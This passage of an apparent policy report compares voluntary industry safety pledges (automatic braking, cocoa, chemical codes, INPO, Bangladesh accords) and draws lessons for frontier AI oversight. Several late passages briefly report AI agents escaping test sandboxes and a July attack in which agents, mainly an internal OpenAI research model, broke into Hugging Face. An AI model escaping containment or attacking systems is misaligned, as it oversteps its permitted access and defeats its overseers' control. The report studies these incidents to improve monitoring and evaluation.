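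The promise probably mattered most to the slowest companies. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche all had rates between 70% and 75% in 2022, and those rates rose by 24 to 26 percentage points in the year of the deadline. Buyers and ratings alone are unlikely to have made four such different companies finish at the same time. If GM had repeated its 15-point rise of the previous year, it would have reached 88% instead of 98%. At its 2017 output of 2.8 million vehicles, the extra ten points equal 280,000 vehicles a year. This figure understates the promise's effect if the promise also drove GM's earlier progress, and overstates it if supply problems had held GM back in 2022.

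IIHS also relied on NHTSA's judgement that a federal rule could not take effect before 2025, three years after the promise's deadline. NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 with a deadline of 2029, seven years after the promise's. The promise may have brought automatic braking forward by less than seven years, because NHTSA wrote its rule when nearly every new car already had a basic version. Without the promise, it might have issued a simpler rule sooner.

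### Looking for a comparison group

To isolate the promise's effect, researchers would need a comparison group of similar vehicles with the same ratings and buyers, but from carmakers that hadn't made the promise. The carmakers that signed account for more than 99% of the American market, so too few non-signers remain for a useful comparison. Vehicles sold in another country with similar ratings might work, though a company that makes automatic braking standard in America may well fit it to the same model elsewhere.

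The weight limit offers something closer, because vehicles above 8,500 pounds had a later deadline. Five companies made such vehicles for the US market.

| Company | Light vehicles with brakes, 2023 | Heavier vehicles, 2020 | Heavier vehicles, 2022 | Heavier vehicles, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 98% | 62% | 76% | 78% |
| General Motors | 98% | 0% | Not reported | 6% |
| Mercedes-Benz | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
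| Nissan | 100% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Stellantis | 96% | 11% | 34% | 47% |

If the deadline drove carmakers to fit the brakes, we would expect a gap like GM's, between 98% and 6%. But GM may instead have had less to gain from fitting them to the heavier vehicles, since many of these are work vans and pickups, and IIHS didn't publish its first crash-avoidance ratings for commercial vehicles until October 2026. Mercedes and Nissan finished their heavier vehicles at least two years early, so the deadline can't explain all of the fitting.

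Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing pickups just below 8,500 pounds with nearly identical ones just above. They could also compare automatic and manual versions of one model, though automatic braking may be harder to combine with a manual gearbox. Either comparison would need figures by model.

In December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* reported that every company had met the final target, after Stellantis fitted automatic emergency braking to all its heavier vehicles in the last permitted year. The target was 95% of a company's whole output, so a company could meet it while leaving the system off some of its heavy trucks, as ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB* points out. IIHS's president still advised buyers to check the window sticker.

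### The stricter federal rule

The promise did not require systems to brake for pedestrians, and its tests covered speeds only up to 25 mph. IIHS said in 2022 that most pedestrian systems worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common. In 2024, Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact* said that performance varied widely and that many systems were unreliable at higher speeds.

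Congress ordered a minimum standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes its requirements.

| | Promise of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a collision at up to 62 mph, and brake at up to 90 mph if a crash is imminent |
| Pedestrians | Nothing | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
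| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's output | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |
| Main deadline | Production year from September 2022, later for heavier vehicles | September 2029, a year later for small manufacturers |
| Consequence of failure | Criticism | The company can't sell the vehicle |

NHTSA forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. No vehicle has yet had to comply with it.

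The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. The agency left it largely unchanged in November 2024, and the group sued in January 2025. It called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Carrier Management (2025), and objected above all to the 62 mph requirement. It also argues that the rule would make cars brake unpredictably. That worry is reasonable, because a car that stops for no reason can cause the kind of crash that automatic braking is meant to prevent. Land Line's *NHTSA* mentions 18 complaints of false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane.

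The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 car models that struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, and the lawsuit is still pending.

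Based on NHTSA's forecast, a two-year delay would lead to at least 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries. The actual numbers would be lower if some companies met the standard early, or if many could not have met it by 2029 anyway.

### Why the carmakers kept the promise

Carmakers kept the promise but went to court over the rule. They had helped settle the promise's details in a series of meetings, and by 2022 most companies' standard systems earned a higher IIHS rating than it required. The promise therefore covered a large share of cars but set a low standard for how well the brakes worked. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly explained high compliance with treaties by how little the treaties required.

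Carmakers' compliance was also hard to fake. Each company had to fit the device to 95% of its vehicles, whereas nobody can calculate such a percentage for vaguely worded AI commitments such as "empowering trust and safety teams". Outsiders could buy a car and test it on a track. A public table also showed every year which companies had fallen behind, and in 2020 Consumer Reports singled out Fiat Chrysler.

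Automatic braking was cheap enough for mass-market cars. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* gives NHTSA's estimate that even the stricter rule would cost $354 million a year, or about $24 per vehicle if the industry sells 15 million a year. Fitting the first systems probably cost more, because most of the vehicles in that estimate already have basic automatic braking. The companies also had more than six years, so they could add the systems as they redesigned their models.

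Buyers wanted automatic brakes, too. The person who pays for them is less likely to crash, so a carmaker can advertise them and recover the cost. Free-riding is therefore much less of a problem than with a precaution that mainly protects strangers. Six carmakers made the brakes standard on every model for 2021, up from two the year before, and IIHS took this to mean that companies thought customers expected them.

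These incentives were weaker for work vehicles, and the results were worse. IIHS published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups two months before it announced that every company had met the final target. In IIHS (2026), marginal and poor ratings were common, though at least one vehicle did well in each test. The tests were far harder than those in the promise. Jalopnik's *More Cars Get IIHS Top Safety Pick Awards Despite Tougher 2026 Rules* (2026) gives speeds of 31, 37 and 43 mph for the vehicle-to-vehicle test, so a van could satisfy the promise and still get a poor rating.

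## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Whether a rule is voluntary or binding doesn't predict its effect very well. Twenty carmakers kept a voluntary promise even though there was no penalty for breaking it, while electronics companies responded to a law on conflict minerals in ways that hurt people in eastern Congo. The table compares the cases on other features that might matter more.

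| Case and what companies had to do | Precision | Outside check | Sanction | Law in the background | Cost to the company | Evidence on incidents | Effect on incidents or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI promises: test, secure and report on models | Mostly low | Almost none before the 2026 accord | Criticism | Little before 2025 | Low for reports, high for pauses | Very weak | Unknown |
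| California's SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework | Up to the company | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | Is itself law | Low | None yet | Unknown |
| Responsible Care: over 100 chemical safety practices | Low | None until 2005, then auditors | Expulsion, never used | Strong from 1992 | Low for safety, higher for pollution | Moderate | Accidents 69% lower in the main estimate and about 29% lower in a more cautious one, pollution no lower |
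| INPO: match the best nuclear plants | Fairly high | Regular inspections by a team of experts | Pressure from peers, dearer or lost insurance | Strong | Partly repaid by fewer shutdowns | Weak, no comparison group | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, cause unclear |
| Bangladesh Accord: repair garment factories | High | Engineers in every factory | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | Weak | About $250,000 per factory, mostly paid by owners | Weak | Fewer deaths across the sector |
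| Bangladesh Alliance: repair garment factories | High | Engineers in every factory | Fees for brands, lost orders for factories | Weak | Similar | Weak on deaths, strong on safety committees | Fewer deaths across the sector |
| Cocoa pledge: certify cocoa, cut child labour | High for the 2020 target | Surveys paid for by the US government | Criticism and a new deadline | A threat that Congress never carried out | High if done properly | Good surveys, no comparison group | Little change per cocoa-growing household |
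| Conflict minerals law: trace and disclose sources | Moderate | Mostly companies' own inquiries | Weakly enforced | Is itself law | Low for companies that bought elsewhere | Fairly strong | More violence near gold mines, more infant deaths near others |
| Workplace inspections: follow safety rules | High | Unannounced government inspectors | Fines | Is itself law | No detectable job losses | Strong | 4% to 9% fewer injuries per inspection |
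| Mine-safety reporting: tell investors about violations | High | Government inspectors | Lower share price | Strong | Low | Moderate | 11% to 13% fewer injuries |
| OSHA's voluntary programme: run an exemplary safety system | Moderate | Reviews by OSHA | Removal, used unreliably | Strong | Unclear | Weak | Unknown |
| Automatic braking: fit it to 95% of vehicles | High | Public yearly counts, cars anyone can test | Criticism | A rule in prospect | Low | Strong on the brakes, weak on the promise | Half as many rear-end crashes with the brakes, promise's share unknown |

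The percentages in the last column measure different things. A chemical accident counted only if it killed someone or put three people in hospital, while a workplace injury counted if it kept someone off work for a day. The ratings for precision and cost are judgements.

Twelve cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Even if precision, outside checks, sanctions, background law and cost were each either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations. The features also tend to occur together, since a law that provides for inspectors usually provides for fines too.

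Only five of the effects come from studies with a comparison group: those of the chemical code, workplace inspections, mine-safety reporting, the conflict minerals law and the Alliance's safety committees. The evidence of better safety is most believable for the inspections, the mine reports and the committees. In all three cases, someone from outside the company checked conditions on site, the company could lose money over what that person found, and the company controlled the hazard. The chemical code had no outside check in its early years, and in the conflict minerals case, phone makers had no control over the militias.

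A shared reputation is a much less reliable sign, because it is common even in industries that nobody considers models of self-regulation. Barnett and King cite research in which a recall by one drug company reduced the value of 50 competitors' shares by 1%, and in which General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. They also note that several self-regulatory bodies benefited their industries even though researchers found no sign that members behaved better. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to protect the industry's image, which they can do without reducing accidents.

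### Rules of thumb and the cases that fit them worst

Studies of the chemical industry found no discernible effect on accidents or emissions after outside audits became compulsory in 2005. This fits badly with the common view, drawn from the failures of voluntary codes, that companies need outside auditors. One explanation is that the auditors certified management systems, not equipment. But ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, also certifies management systems, and *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that it led to better environmental performance in a sample of thousands of American factories. The factories that adopted it were already cleaner than others, so self-selection may explain some of the result.

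Another possible explanation is how much a company loses if it fails the audit. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) reports that American carmakers require many of their suppliers to have ISO 14001 certification. A parts factory that loses its certificate could lose its largest customers, as could a garment factory in Bangladesh that refused repairs. A chemical company that lost its certificate would at worst have had to leave a trade association. This explanation fits the cases, but nobody has tested it directly.

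The conflict minerals law is the strongest evidence against the idea that binding law always does better than a promise, because companies could comply most cheaply by leaving the region. A law is more likely to reduce harm if the cheapest way to comply is to make the dangerous activity safer. An AI law could have the same problem. A developer that must report every escape during a test can reduce its reports by building better sandboxes or by running fewer tests. Lawmakers could discourage the latter by also requiring developers to do a minimum amount of testing and publish the number of runs.

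The braking promise shows that companies sometimes keep promises that carry no penalties. It was precise and public, but so was the cocoa industry's target of cutting the worst forms of child labour by 70%, which the companies missed by a wide margin. Carmakers could fit the brakes in their own factories and charge buyers for them, whereas chocolate companies would have had to change what happened on farms they didn't own, and few customers could have seen the difference.

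AI developers control their own test environments much as mine owners control their mines, so containing agents in those environments is well suited to either a voluntary commitment or a law. Developers have far less control over what people do with a model after downloading its weights.

### Reviews of many voluntary programmes

Research on voluntary environmental programmes covers many more cases, but it mostly measures pollution, not accidents. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews the early studies and offers a framework for assessing the programmes' effects. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) explains that a programme's effect depends on how many companies join and how much the average member improves.

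Many voluntary programmes have too few members to matter much. Performance Track, for years the flagship voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. If there were 200,000 facilities of equal size and every member halved its pollution, the total would fall by only 0.14%. Coglianese and Nash also describe a "participation paradox", in which the programmes with the best rewards attract the fewest members because governments make them hard to enter. Frontier AI has little trouble with membership, since most of the leading American developers sign the commitments the White House proposes. The overall effect of those commitments therefore depends mainly on their average effect on each company.

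The EPA's 33/50 programme shows how hard it is to measure that effect. In 1990 the agency began encouraging companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. An early study credited the programme with a reduction of about 28% in its first three years. A later one found that companies had made most of the reductions before the programme began, and these counted because the baseline was 1988. In the chemical industry, the benefit disappeared when another researcher left out two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway under an international treaty.

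Members of 33/50 may also have received an unofficial reward in the form of fewer inspections. The EPA had promised them no special treatment, but Potoski and Prakash report that inspections of members fell by 6.6%, while inspections of other companies rose by 8%. If inspections reduce pollution, as they reduce injuries, inspecting members less would have worked against the programme.

Estimates for other programmes are mostly smaller. Morgenstern and Pizer's *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs* summarises a study of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The magazine Resources (2007) gives the range of effects as zero to 28%, or zero to 10% for the energy programmes alone. The 28% figure comes from 33/50, the only programme outside energy and climate, and later researchers disputed that estimate.

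*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), the broadest of these reviews, pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous governance did more to improve their members' environmental performance. This supports the case for checks and sanctions, but rigorous programmes may also attract companies that would have improved anyway, and pooling the studies doesn't remove this bias because most of them share it.

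Certification schemes have a similar problem. STAP's *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020), written by scientific advisers to an international environmental fund, found only 37 studies that tried to measure the schemes' effects. It warns that companies that already use good practices are the most likely to join, so a certificate may change little.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes can at best modestly supplement regulation. They think these programmes work best when a government can check members' claims and mandatory rules are a real possibility.

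### The threat of law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an economic theory of why that possibility matters. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so companies can prevent a campaign by improving their conduct just enough that the law is no longer worth fighting for.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign certain to win it would cost $40 million. The public would gain $60 million, so the industry could prevent the campaign by voluntarily making improvements worth slightly more than that to the public. Both sides might be better off, because the public would save the cost of the campaign and the industry would avoid a stricter law.

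The industry can offer less when the threat is weaker. If the campaign had an even chance of success, voluntary improvements worth $20 million would be about enough, because the law would then add another $80 million, and a 50% chance of gaining that would only just cover the cost of the campaign. If the chance of success fell to 40%, the industry wouldn't need to offer anything. The theory predicts weak promises when a president opposes AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, and the September accord's terms on auditors fit this prediction.

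A scandal has the opposite effect because it makes campaigning easier and more likely to succeed. This fits the timing of Responsible Care, INPO and the Bangladesh agreements, all of which followed disasters. It also fits 33/50, since the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals before it launched the programme.

Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut toxic releases more when membership in conservation groups rose. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, but places with many conservationists may also have customers who avoid polluters and officials who enforce existing rules strictly. Morgenstern and Pizer's comparison of seven programmes is less favourable to the theory, since adding rewards and penalties seemed to make little difference to how well the programmes worked. With so few programmes, though, they could easily have missed a real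 difference.

The theory also assumes that companies keep their promises once the campaign is over. In the cocoa case, the lawmakers' threat to revive the labelling bill lost much of its force after the companies missed the first deadline and Congress didn't act.

### Whether pledges delay better rules or prepare them

A pledge that makes a law seem less necessary may also prevent a law that would have worked better. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If most AI companies joined an accord, pressure for legislation could therefore fall even if the accord changed little. But the experiments measured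 people's responses, not whether legislatures passed fewer laws.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Cocoa is the clearest example among the cases. A voluntary protocol replaced the proposed label in 2001, and nearly two decades later the industry had missed its targets and no labelling law had taken effect. In offshore drilling, the oil industry's institute published a voluntary practice in 1993 and resisted a compulsory version, which came only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. Potoski and Prakash say the Bush administration also set up voluntary climate programmes instead of new mandatory ones.

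Some promises also prepared the way for laws. By the time the US car safety regulator issued its braking rule, nearly every new car had a basic system, and engineers had years of experience with them. California could require AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks because many had already written one. A few months before the state enacted this requirement in SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that used the industry's expertise but checked its claims independently. Under the law, each company still decides what to promise, which is the main weakness of the frameworks.

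Companies may hold back if they expect their promises to become law. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, argue that self-regulation can prevent legislation, but if it fails to, regulators may demand more from companies that have shown they can do more. An AI developer that proves it can monitor every internal agent makes it harder for the industry to argue that a monitoring rule is impractical. That helps the public, but it gives the developer a reason not to disclose its monitoring ability.

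If a voluntary pledge delays a stronger law, even a short delay can cancel the pledge's benefit. Suppose an industry has ten serious incidents a year, and a law that would cut them by 30% is two years away. Without a pledge, the industry would have 76 incidents over ten years. A pledge that cuts incidents by 10% until the law takes effect would lower that total to 74 if it didn't delay the law. If it delayed the law by one year, the total would be 76 again, and if it delayed the law by three years, the total would be 80.

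The braking promise and the cocoa pledge both had deadlines, so a deadline alone doesn't determine whether a pledge delays legislation or prepares for it. The carmakers' promise also produced equipment that regulators could test and a yearly count of the cars each company had fitted with it. The cocoa companies had little to show at each deadline and then set a new one. An AI pledge is more useful to future lawmakers if it produces incident records and counts of test runs that they can build on.

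### How closely frontier AI resembles nuclear power

Of the industries in the table, nuclear power looks most like frontier AI in some respects. Only about a dozen companies train the most capable models, their chief executives know one another, and a disaster at one would probably bring new restrictions on all of them. A group this small can agree on standards and notice who has fallen behind.

The differences are large, though. When American utilities founded INPO, most had regional monopolies, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a less careful competitor. AI developers compete for customers and release similar models within weeks of one another. Utilities could also share their methods more freely than AI developers, whose methods for training agents may be their most valuable secrets. In this respect AI is closer to offshore drilling, which had no equivalent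 of INPO before its own disaster.

Reactors also change slowly. An inspector who learned what a well-run plant looked like in 1985 could still use most of that knowledge in 1995. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had abilities that no model had three years earlier, and a containment standard written one year may be useless the next.

INPO and the federal regulator could also count emergency shutdowns, which are easy to define and hard for utilities to hide. AI developers have no agreed way to count losses of control.

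INPO was backed by a regulator that could close plants and an insurer that could stop covering them. No American agency has a comparable power over AI models, though California has proposed one.

### A standards body and outside evaluators

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

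FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, isn't voluntary in the way the AI commitments are. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business. FINRA itself answers to the SEC. An AI body set up this way would have the outside check, sanctions and legal backing that most AI commitments lack. If AI companies created a similar private body without the law behind it, the result would be closer to Responsible Care.

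A law might also be necessary because antitrust rules limit how far competitors can punish one another. A group of AI developers that could delay a competitor's release might break those rules. A statute could solve this by defining the group's powers and putting a government agency in charge of it.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and leading Chinese companies test each other's models. INPO also borrows inspectors from other utilities, and people who build similar systems know where to look for problems. But the borrowed inspectors have little to gain from giving another plant a bad grade, whereas an AI company could gain months of sales by finding fault with a competitor's model, and might learn something about how the model works.

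A body that tests models only before release would also have missed the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for it. Evaluators who work inside a company could cover internal models too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants them to have "employee-like access", and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require embedded evaluators.

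Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix problems and clear responsibilities. The chemical audits and the Bangladesh inspections support her point that testing needs consequences to change behaviour. Measurement standards will take longer, because researchers don't yet agree on which tests predict dangerous behaviour. Evaluators could start by recording escapes, near misses and the number of test runs the same way at every company.

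Her point about telling outsiders matters most for failures like the one before the July attack, when OpenAI's leaders did not grasp what an internal team had already seen. An embedded evaluator who could report only to those leaders might have made no difference. An evaluator required to inform a regulator that could suspend the tests would have had a much better chance of preventing the attack.
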